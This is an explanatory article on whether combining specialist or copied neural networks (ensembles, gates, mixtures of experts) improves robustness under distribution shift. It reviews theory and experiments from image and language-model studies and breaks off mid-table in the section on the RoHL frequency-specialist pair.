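# Whether combining specialist models improves robustness over single models, and how to test the claim

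## What the claim says and how robustness is measured

Combining models is one of the older techniques in machine learning. An engineer trains several neural networks for the same job and merges their outputs by averaging, by voting, or by a rule for choosing which network to trust on each input. Weather forecasters also combine models, and a random forest pools the outputs of many decision trees. People usually combine models to improve accuracy. Many also expect the combination to be more robust, meaning that it holds up better than a single network on inputs unlike its training data, especially when the networks are specialists. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the combination is compared with.

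### Members, ensembles and gates

Take a program that names the animal in a photograph. Its makers train three networks, one on daylight photos, one on infrared photos from the night and one on photos from foggy days. Each network is a *member* of the combination. Each is also a *specialist*, which means a member trained or tuned for one part of the data, one kind of disturbance or one kind of task. Given a photo x, member i produces an output fᵢ(x), here a probability for each animal, and the combined output is a weighted sum:

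output(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

The weights gᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to one. In an *ensemble* they are constants, and every member runs on every photo and counts for, say, one third. A *gate* is a rule, usually learned, that sets the weights for each input.

Suppose the photo shows a fox at night, and the daylight, night and fog members give "fox" probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. Equal weights produce 0.5. A gate that recognises a night photo might set the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which produces 0.78. But the gate can itself fail on an unfamiliar input. If it misclassifies the photo as daylight and sets the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.29, well below the plain average.

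Voting fits the same formula. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, point out that with two possible answers, a majority vote makes exactly the same errors as an average of the members' zero-or-one votes. A *router* is a gate that picks one complete model and leaves the others idle. In a *mixture of experts*, the gate weights or selects among expert networks, often inside single layers of a larger model. Cui, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing*, distinguish dense gating, where every expert may contribute, from sparse gating, which saves computation by setting all but a few weights to zero. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, define a gate that computes a score for each expert and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one.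 The sparse version keeps only the k highest scores. An *oracle gate* is a hypothetical gate that always picks a member that is right, if there is one. Its accuracy is an upper limit for any router over the same members.

Gated experts date back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), whose training procedure divided a vowel-recognition task into subtasks simple enough for very small networks. Hinton explains why the experts specialise in his lecture notes, *Mixtures of Experts*. If all the experts are trained on the error of their average, each learns to compensate for the others' mistakes, even when that pushes its own output away from the right answer. They specialise when training instead compares each expert with the right answer separately and weights its error by the probability that the gate picks it. Each expert then learns mainly from the cases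 it receives, the gate shifts weight towards experts with below-average error, and the two processes reinforce each other.

### What can shift

*In-distribution* data come from the same source as the training data, while *shifted data* come from a different source. Shifts take several forms. A corruption degrades the input, for instance with noise, blur or simulated fog. A new domain supplies intact inputs from other circumstances. In *Accuracy on the Line*, for example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested animal classifiers on photos from camera traps absent from the training set, and tested classifiers trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 on images from 2016 to 2018. A reversed misleading cue is a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but accompanies a wrong one in the test, such as snow for a classifier trained on images of wolves mainly on snow. A new task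 requires something that training did not cover, such as answering a legal question with a language model tuned on mathematics. In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input, often invisibly, to cause an error.

Robustness to one form of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to unaltered photographs collected in a different way. To test models on a new domain, experimenters therefore use a *held-out domain*, a data source excluded from both training and tuning.

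### Four claims under one name

"The combination is more robust" can mean at least four things. On shifted data, the combination beats

1. its average member;
2. its best member;
3. a single model given the same resources;
4. what its own in-distribution accuracy predicts.

Each version of the claim uses a different *comparator*, the model or combination that the result is measured against. Suppose the three animal networks score 69%, 75% and 81% on shifted photos, and their ensemble scores 78%. The ensemble is three points better than the average member and three points worse than the best one. The second comparison is a little unfair to the ensemble, since the makers may not know in advance which member will do best on new photos. Still, if a small trial would have told them, they could have used that member alone with a third of the computation.

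The three scores don't show how a single model with the same resources would perform. Finding out requires training one. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question for ensembles by comparing them with larger single networks. A comparison is at *matched compute* when both sides may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as arithmetic operations or tokens of text.

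### Why the average member is easy to beat

A loss is a number for how wrong an output is. Squared error is one example, and it is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. For any convex loss L, a result known as Jensen's inequality says that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

L(average of the fᵢ) ≤ average of the L(fᵢ)

The Introduction to Machine Learning slides *Why/When Does Bagging Help?* derive that, for squared error, the ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus the spread of their outputs, measured as the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose a photo shows 10 geese and two counting networks output 10 and 16. Their squared errors are 0 and 36, which average 18. The mean output is 13, with a squared error of 9. Both outputs are 3 away from that mean, so the spread is 9, and 18 − 9 gives the ensemble's squared error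 of 9.

The ensemble has half the loss of its average member but does much worse than the first network, which was right. Jensen's inequality bounds the ensemble's loss by the average member's loss, and therefore by the worst member's, but not by the best member's.

The inequality holds for every input, whether familiar or shifted, and the gain in squared error is strictly positive whenever the members disagree. An experiment showing that the averaged prediction has a lower squared error than the average member on shifted data therefore only confirms the algebra. A gate may not beat even the average member, because the inequality then refers to an average taken with the gate's own weights, which may favour the wrong members. In the fox example, where the right output is 1, the average member has a squared error of 0.34 and the misled gate has one of 0.50.

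Averaging more models is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, because each answer counts as either right or wrong and the resulting error measure is not convex. Mattei and Garreau trained a small network to tell melanomas from benign growths in images of skin, then averaged repeated runs with different units randomly switched off each time. As they added runs, a convex loss (cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes) fell steadily, but accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear pattern. Accuracy rose with the number of runs on images that the average of very many runs would classify correctly, and fell on the rest.

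Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *When are ensembles really effective?* that a majority vote can make up to twice as many errors as its average member. In their example, if 49% of the members are perfect and the other 51% all fail on the same fifth of the inputs, the average error rate is 10.2%, but the vote is wrong 20% of the time.

Theisen and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and rule them out with a condition they call competence. For any given size, majorities up to that size must favor the right answer at least as often as they oppose it. When this condition holds, the vote's error rate is no higher than the average member's. It held for their image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on the corrupted versions they checked. They found slight violations on two of seven language tasks. But those image networks were generalists that differed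 only in their random starting points. Specialists make the pathological case more likely. For example, if only the night member can read infrared photos, the other two outvote it on every infrared photo where they make the same mistake.

### When members fail together

How much averaging can gain depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which members fail on the same inputs. Let each of M members have errors with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average then contains M variance terms of s² and M(M − 1) covariance terms of r s², all divided by M². This simplifies to

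variance of the averaged error = s² [r + (1 − r)/M]

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman use this textbook formula in the chapter *Random Forests* to explain why the method is designed to make its trees differ. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds that r can stand for the average correlation when the correlation differs between pairs. With four members and r = 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.40 s², which is 60% lower than for one member. With r = 0.8, it is 0.85 s², which is only 15% lower. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance always stays above r s².

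Robustness depends on the value of r on shifted data. Four networks may make separate errors on clear photos but all mistake a patch of fog for a sheep. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.8 under the shift, the ensemble loses most of the proportional gain it showed in-distribution. Theisen and colleagues show a related limit for voting, where the fraction of errors that a vote removes cannot exceed the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate. If members err on 20% of inputs and disagree on only 5%, voting can remove at most a quarter of their errors.

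Variance is also only part of the error. *Diversification Across Predictors* (Li, 2026), a study of stock-return forecasts, uses a decomposition with a separate term for bias, the part of the error that points the same way every time. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share. In Li's simulation, mixing linear models with two types of neural network lowered the error correlation and raised the gain, compared with ensembles of one type. The theoretical case for diverse members, and by extension for specialists, is that different training should produce different mistakes.

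It has a drawback that doesn't appear in the formula, which gives every member the same s². A specialist may be very poor outside its own area. If two members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9, their plain average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. That is half the mean of the two variances, but two and a half times the variance of the better member. A gate could avoid this loss if it correctly identified the better member on an unfamiliar kind of input.

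### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data as well, which makes a raw gain hard to interpret. Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, the other 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, yet it lost 14 points to the shift where the first lost five. To separate the two effects they introduced *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts:

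effective robustness = measured shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

The prediction comes from a trend line through many ordinary single models. Suppose that for the animal photos the line is

shifted accuracy = 1.5 × in-distribution accuracy − 60

The average member scores 90% in-distribution, for which the line predicts 75% on shifted photos. The ensemble scores 92% in-distribution, for which the line predicts 78%. If the ensemble does score 78% on shifted photos, its raw gain is three points and its effective robustness is zero. If it scores 80%, its effective robustness is two points. Even in the first case, a user gets three more right answers per hundred shifted photos, which is worth having. But the line predicts the same gain for any other model that scores 92% in-distribution, such as a larger network.

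The line is seldom straight when accuracies are plotted as plain percentages, so researchers first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 92% is about three times as large as one from 50% to 52%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the procedure, in which researchers collect both accuracies for a set of reference models, fit a line on the logit scale, and read the prediction for the new model off that line.

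The prediction is only as reliable as the line's fit, and a figure for effective robustness means little where the points do not form a line. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and found that the points lay very close to a line for many shifts. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by the same procedure, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the transformed scale. For tissue slides from a new hospital, the points barely formed a line, and models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Some kinds of added noise also broke the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant or misleading features can even reverse the slope, so that models that do better in-distribution do worse after the shift.

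Positive effective robustness can also mislead, since a model can rise above the line while losing accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data. Networks hardened against deliberate attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of Taori and colleagues' video tests, but the hardened versions of one common network scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues therefore also call for measuring relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the intervention minus the shifted accuracy without it. A useful method needs both measures to be positive.

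Effective robustness is hard to apply to specialists because it assumes that the models being compared share an in-distribution test set, and a daylight network and a night network do not. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the original version "single-ID" because it relies on one such test set. Combined specialists have also seen more kinds of photograph than either network alone, and more varied data was the only thing that improved robustness across several natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' experiments. However, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that a larger training set with the same distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. If three specialists together outperform a network trained only on daylight photos, the improvement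 may come from the added night and fog photos, and one network trained on all three collections might do as well.

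## Averaging several copies of one network on shifted images

The simplest ensemble, called a deep ensemble, averages the outputs of several copies of one network, none of them a specialist. The copies train on the same data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Any robustness the ensemble gains must therefore come from the averaging rather than from extra data.

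### Why disagreement looked like protection

Between 2017 and 2020, many researchers came to see deep ensembles as especially robust. Abe and colleagues, who later tested this view, point to two papers in particular. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that ensembles give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on shifted data and found ensembles less overconfident than the others.

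The usual argument that deep ensembles are robust is that training forces their members to agree on familiar images but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. On an unfamiliar image, their outputs should then differ, which warns the user, and averaging should cancel some of their separate mistakes. Belief in their robustness is still common. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes deep ensembles as robust to distribution shift and says engineers have adopted them in safety-critical applications for that reason. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) also says they give robust uncertainty estimates under shift.

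Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its members. They asked whether a single, better network would behave in the same way.

### Ensembles on the single-network line

They first tested for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. They based the trend line for this prediction on 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet classifiers from Taori and colleagues. They built the ensembles from five copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures, averaging four copies of the same architecture at a time.

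The experiments used three kinds of shifted data. The first was ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, its counterpart for CIFAR-10. The second was CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses shrunken pictures from ImageNet. The third was corrupted versions of the original test images.

The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. They were more accurate than their members on both in-distribution and shifted images, and the gain on shifted images was about what the line predicts for any network with the ensemble's in-distribution accuracy. The same held for the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which measure the quality of predicted probabilities. Under severe corruptions, the single networks no longer followed a clear line, but the ensembles were scattered over the same region.

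Abe and colleagues report that every line had a correlation above 0.84 and that the coefficients for ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1%. The evidence is stronger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. On ImageNetV2 the coefficients were 0.101 for ensembles and 0.105 for single networks, and each line explained over 99% of the variation in error. On CINIC-10 they were 0.039 and 0.029. The absolute difference is only 0.01, but the ensembles' coefficient is a third larger. Chance could easily produce such a gap, since the standard errors are 0.002 and 0.006, and the lines explained only 85% to 88% of the variation. The published figures for CIFAR-10.1 are identical to those for CINIC-10, which leaves the plot as the evidence for CIFAR-10.1.

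Copies of one architecture may be too alike for averaging to add robustness. To check, Abe and colleagues sorted their single networks into groups of similar accuracy and averaged four networks drawn at random from each group, so that an ensemble could mix architectures and training methods. These mixed ensembles also fell on the line, as did several methods that imitate an ensemble inside one network, such as averaging repeated runs with different units switched off. The only sign of extra robustness came from one calibration measure on CIFAR-10.1, and it did not recur on CINIC-10 or ImageNetV2.

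### Gains on the same images

Two models can have the same overall score but get different images right. If an ensemble improved accuracy in a way that a larger network doesn't, it might get images right that the larger network would still get wrong. The second test therefore compared gains image by image.

Abe and colleagues improved on a single ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, in two ways, by averaging four ResNet-18s and by training one much wider network. Both reached a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Abe and colleagues then measured how much each alternative improved on the single ResNet-18's score for each image.

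The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, so averaging and widening helped on largely the same images. Part of this correlation is automatic because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18, and both alternatives have plenty of room to improve on an image it gets badly wrong. To account for this, Abe and colleagues made the same comparison between two ensembles of similar accuracy, and between two single networks. They found no statistically significant difference between these patterns and the original one. They got the same result with a different starting network and CINIC-10.

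However, the comparison matched the models' scores but not their sizes. The single network was four times as wide as a ResNet-18. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the wide network had about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18, while the ensemble had four times as many. Abe and colleagues showed that a single network can reproduce the ensemble's behaviour, but not that it can do so with as few weights.

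### Disagreement as a sign of shift

An ensemble can be unsure for two different reasons. Suppose one network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Each is fairly confident, but they disagree, and their average is 0.5. If both networks had said 0.5, the average would be the same without any disagreement. Abe and colleagues separate the two cases with an exact identity:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

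Uncertainty here is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, and disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. With two classes, the first pair has a disagreement of 0.32 and an average uncertainty of 0.18, and the second has a disagreement of 0 and an average uncertainty of 0.5. Both pairs therefore have a total uncertainty of 0.5.

Disagreement rises on shifted images, as the earlier researchers had found. But the members also become less sure individually, and unsure members tend to disagree more on familiar images too. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure, and found nearly the same disagreement on both. In most cases the difference was a few per cent or less, and often it was statistically insignificant. Some differences were larger, such as for one network under the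 heaviest noise, but they followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets.

This method can detect extra disagreement where it exists. Abe and colleagues ran the same comparison on a Gaussian process, a statistical model designed to be more uncertain farther from its training data. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its variance was much higher in the test range, even at equal levels of background noise.

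Disagreement between the copies is also a poor way to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of a larger network on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of images from outside those classes, including textures, tissue slides and random noise. They set each detector to accept 95% of images from the known classes and counted how many outside images it also accepted.

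| Signal | Foreign images let through, on average |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 79% |
| Entropy of one network's output | 62% |
| Entropy averaged over five networks | 57% |
| Energy score of one network | 48% |
| Energy score averaged over five networks | 43% |

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. The energy score uses the network's raw outputs before they are turned into probabilities. Averaging helped with both scores, but choosing a better score for one network helped more than adding four networks. Disagreement outperformed entropy on one collection of images that a trained network misjudges with high confidence. That makes sense, since members can disagree strongly only when each is confident.

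Training two networks from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they will disagree on unfamiliar data, but an engineer can deliberately build ensemble members that do. In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) makes random changes to a hidden layer of one trained network, then adjusts the next layer so that the outputs still match on a set of familiar data. The altered copies can still disagree on other data.

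### Why averaging resembles widening

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They study random-feature models, which are simplified networks with one hidden layer. The hidden units keep their random initial weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs:

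h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

Here D is the number of hidden units, φ(ωᵢ, x) is the response of unit i to the input x, ωᵢ are its frozen random weights, and θᵢ is the weight that training adjusts. The model is overparameterised when D exceeds N, the number of training examples. Many settings of θ then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Members of an ensemble share the training data and differ only in their random hidden units.

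The argument begins with a single model that gets wider and wider. Its predictions depend on how similarly the hidden units respond to different inputs, which the average product of their responses measures. As the number of units grows, this average settles at a fixed value, and chance drops out of the prediction:

h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

K holds the similarities between the training inputs, k(x) holds the similarities between x and each of them, and y holds the training answers.

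In a member of finite width, each hidden unit's response to a new input x is a weighted sum of the unit's responses to the training inputs, plus a remainder uncorrelated with those responses. The trained weights combine the weighted sums into exactly h∞(x), the infinitely wide model's prediction, whichever random units the member has. The remainders add a random deviation to that prediction. If these deviations average to zero, averaging over infinitely many members gives h∞(x).

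They do so when the responses follow a Gaussian distribution, because the remainder is then independent of the training responses and has mean zero. Dern and colleagues state that the equality also holds under two much weaker conditions, that extreme responses are rare and that the responses to the training inputs are not redundant. The second condition fails for ReLU units, the most common kind, but holds for arbitrarily close approximations to them.

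Those weaker conditions do not guarantee exact equality. Suppose there is one training example, with the answer 1. Each hidden unit responds to it with 1 or 2, equally often, and always responds to the new input with 1. The infinitely wide model predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A member with two hidden units predicts 1, 0.6 or 0.5, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 0.675, so the ensemble differs from the wide model even though both conditions hold. The practical conclusion still holds, because the gap in this example shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D and is only about 0.0005 with 200 units. When Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models with ReLU units, they saw no perceptible difference from the infinitely wide model.

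With a finite budget, averaging M independent members divides the variance of the prediction by M, and making one model M times wider divides it by about as much. If both approaches have the same expected prediction and nearly the same variance, they have nearly the same expected error on shifted inputs as well as familiar ones.

With Gaussian responses, the single model has slightly lower variance, because the variance of a model with D units and N training examples is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). Given 12 training examples, the average of four 200-unit models has a variance proportional to 1/(4 × 187), or 1/748. One 800-unit model has a variance proportional to 1/787, about 5% lower. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that, for a fixed total size, one large random-feature model performs best and overparameterised ensembles come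 close to it.

The theory also explains why disagreement is a weak sign of shift. If each member scatters around the infinitely wide model, the spread among members measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity, not necessarily how far the input lies from the training data. The two quantities coincide for Gaussian responses but differed clearly when Dern and colleagues tried ReLU units.

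Dern and colleagues tested this on real networks by training small three-layer networks on 12,000 records of Californian house prices. Ensembles had nearly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. However, larger systems depart from the theory in important ways. Real networks learn their features, whereas a random-feature model's features stay fixed. Engineers also often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. Dern and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times the penalty's strength, which ensures they are close only when the penalty is light. The theory also requires more adjustable weights than training examples. In their experiments with fewer weights, the ensemble and the large model behaved quite differently.

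### What ensembles still offer

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable but compute-intensive way to improve a network. An engineer with a working network can train it four more times and expect better results on both familiar and shifted images. Looking for a single larger network that does equally well may require a new architecture and a new search for training settings, and it doesn't always succeed.

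The size of the improvement depends on the task. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles give the right answers roughly 20% more probability than a single network does on standard image benchmarks. When the task was to classify the nodes or edges of a graph, such as a citation network, the improvement over a single model of the same size was below 1%, and it was no larger on shifted data.

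Combining several copies also protects against an unlucky seed. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), five copies of one ImageNet classifier scored between 74.25% and 74.46% on the ordinary test. But one method for detecting foreign images let through 47% of them with one copy and 85% with another. An engineer could not have used the ordinary test scores to choose the better copy. Combining the copies made detection better and more stable.

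Fang and colleagues also present a theorem in favour of ensembles, for linear classifiers that separate two Gaussian clouds of points. Under the theorem, after a transformation that straightens the trend line, the ensemble's gap between familiar and shifted accuracy is no larger than the average of its members' gaps. This again compares the ensemble only with its average member. The theorem also can't show that several models are better than one, because the sum of several linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier of the same size.

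The inequality also fails for some sets of members. For example, two classifiers could have weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), where the first coordinate separates the classes and the shift runs along the third. Each has a gap proportional to 1/√3, or about 0.58. Their sum has weights (2, 0, 2) and a larger gap, proportional to 2/√8, or about 0.71. Averaging cancels the second weight, where the members differ, so the weight they share along the shift makes up a larger part of the result.

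### Ensembles against larger models at a fixed budget

Researchers have recently tested language models under stricter controls than Abe and colleagues used for images, fixing the training data, the number of parameters or the computation. They mostly measure loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the actual next words.

Ensembles do well when data is scarce and the model has to read it many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text and trained single models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned the penalty on large weights for each size, and the best value reached about 30 times the usual one. They estimated that the loss of single models would level off at 3.43 as the models grew. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.34 as members were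 added, or at 3.27 with settings tuned for ensembles. These limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of three that they trained scored below 3.43, so with about two thirds as many parameters, it beat their largest single model.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-equality that holds for random-feature models. Kim and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Allen-Zhu and Li. When several features can each identify the right answer, a single network tends to learn only one, while independently trained networks may learn different ones. The theory assumes frozen features, which prevent this, so it omits what may be the main benefit of an ensemble. The heavy penalty on large weights also puts these models well outside the theorem's conditions.

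However, Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size and beat the estimated limit for single models. So one small network could hold most of what the ensemble had learned, although ordinary training did not produce such a network.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also found that ensembles did better than single models on repeated data. With 100 million tokens of text, ensembles of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models with the same number of parameters and the same training budget. The single models were weaker baselines, though, because they were trained without a penalty on large weights. Yang and colleagues did score each model at its best point in training, which limits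 the harm from overfitting, but a tuned penalty might still have narrowed the gap.

When fresh data is plentiful, a single model often does better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of models with single models on equal budgets, and most of the ensembles did worse. In one of their series, three models with 21.4 million parameters each reached a combined loss of 0.839 per byte of text. A single model with 50.7 million parameters, fewer than the three had together, reached 0.813.

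Whether an averaged pair beats a single model can depend on whether the experimenter fixes the amount of training data or the total compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged two models of 371 million parameters and got a loss of 0.5594. A single model of 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, did worse, at 0.5650. A single model of 598 million parameters, trained on more text with nearly the same total compute as the pair, also scored 0.5594. The comparison is rough because these were existing models at different stages of training.

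Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the single model's advantage generally shrinks as models grow. The gain from averaging falls with size, but the errors that averaging can't remove fall faster. If these trends continue, pairs will eventually overtake larger single models. The estimated crossover lies between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member for one family at equal training compute, and between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion for another at fixed data. Ranges this wide give little indication of when a crossover would happen or whether the trends will last that long.

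Their results on specialised text bear most directly on robustness. The ensemble members disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal mathematical proofs than on web text, in some cases several times as much. Many ensembles beat single models on this text at equal budgets. If the same ensembles do worse than single models on ordinary text but better on unfamiliar text, they do better under shift than their ordinary performance predicts, which is the pattern Abe and colleagues looked for in images and did not find. Confirming it would require a trend line through many single language models and a check on how unfamiliar each kind of text was, since some of the models may have been trained on it.

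These language-model results are consistent with the finding for images, where averaging copies of a network improves accuracy on shifted data by about as much as the in-distribution gain predicts. But they weaken the broader conclusion that a larger single model is always an adequate substitute for an ensemble. An ensemble can be the better use of a budget when data is scarce, although one larger model is usually better when there is plenty of fresh data, at least at the model sizes tested so far.

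## Pairing two networks trained against opposite kinds of image corruption

Copies of one network tend to fail on the same images, which limits the benefit of averaging their outputs. Specialists should make more varied mistakes. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) ran an early, direct test of this idea in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*. They trained one image classifier against noise and blur and another against changes in contrast, averaged their outputs, and compared the result with an ordinary ensemble of two networks. They call the combination RoHL, for a robust mixture of a high-frequency and a low-frequency expert. RoHL made far fewer errors on corrupted images than the ordinary ensemble, but its networks had also received training that the ordinary ones had not.

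### High- and low-frequency corruptions

Frequency in an image means how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A sky that fades slowly from pale to dark is a low-frequency pattern, while fur and film grain are high-frequency patterns. To classify a corruption, researchers look at the change it makes. If X is the clean image and C(X) the corrupted one, the change is C(X) − X. A filter H keeps only the high-frequency part of that change:

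high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared pixel values. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used this measure to compare corruptions in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Random noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has a much larger high-frequency share than a natural photo. Blur removes fine detail, so its change also lies largely in the high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter broad, low-frequency patterns. However, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) calls Gaussian blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because the low frequencies remain in a blurred image.

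A network can classify images using either broad patterns or fine detail. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photos, accuracy exceeded 30% with only blobs of colour and reached 50% with only fine detail that people can barely see. Training on noisy images makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. It then handles noise and many kinds of blur better, but fog and contrast changes worse. Training against deliberate attacks has a similar effect. In one case Yin and colleagues report, it cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 86% to 55%.

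This trade-off is the argument for using two specialists. But Yin and colleagues also found that it can be reduced within one network through varied data augmentation, which means adding many kinds of altered copies of the training images. One such method, AutoAugment, improved accuracy on nearly every corruption they tested. Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). A fair test of specialists should therefore compare them with an ensemble whose members were all trained with the same augmentations.

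Training a network on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not guarantee protection against that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

### How the specialists are trained

Saikia and colleagues did their detailed comparisons on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using an 18-layer network. Both specialists begin with the training method Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019). It applies random chains of operations to each image, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network if its outputs for the different versions diverge.

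The low-frequency specialist then trains for 15 more passes through the data, with the contrast of the images altered. Unlike training on the fog-like noise, training on this simple change also improved accuracy under other low-frequency corruptions, namely fog, frost and altered brightness.

The high-frequency specialist gets its extra passes on images with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. It also trains from the start with a smoothness penalty on its first layer. That layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where simple patterns such as edges occur. For a map with values x, the penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring values:

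penalty = Σ |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

A row with the values 0, 5, 0, 5 has a penalty of 15, and a row with 0, 2, 4, 5 has a penalty of 5. Noise in an image makes the first layer respond strongly at scattered points, which disrupts the later layers. Adding the penalty, multiplied by 0.00001, to the usual loss trains the layer to respond more evenly. The penalty worked best on the first layer and lost its effect deeper in the network.

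The specialists have different strengths, but the noise-and-blur specialist misclassifies more clean images than a plain AugMix network does. The plain network misclassified 11.8% of clean images and 40.9% of corrupted ones, averaged over 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The contrast specialist's error rates were 11.8% and 39.1%. The noise-and-blur specialist's were 13.2% and 32.5% without the penalty, and 16.0% and 31.5% with it.

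Saikia and colleagues combine the specialists by averaging their class probabilities. RoHL has no gate, so it is an ensemble, although they call it a mixture of experts. They also tried learned merging models and found that the improvement did not justify the added complexity. Averaging already gives the more confident member somewhat more influence. If noise causes the contrast specialist to spread its probability almost evenly over ten classes, its output barely affects the ranking, and the other specialist's output determines the prediction. Averaging fails when the unsuited specialist is confident but wrong.

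### Where the 13 points come from

The ImageNet-100 experiments include two ordinary pairs, whose members share the same training recipe, and two pairs of specialists.

| Members | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain AugMix networks | 10.9% | 39.1% |
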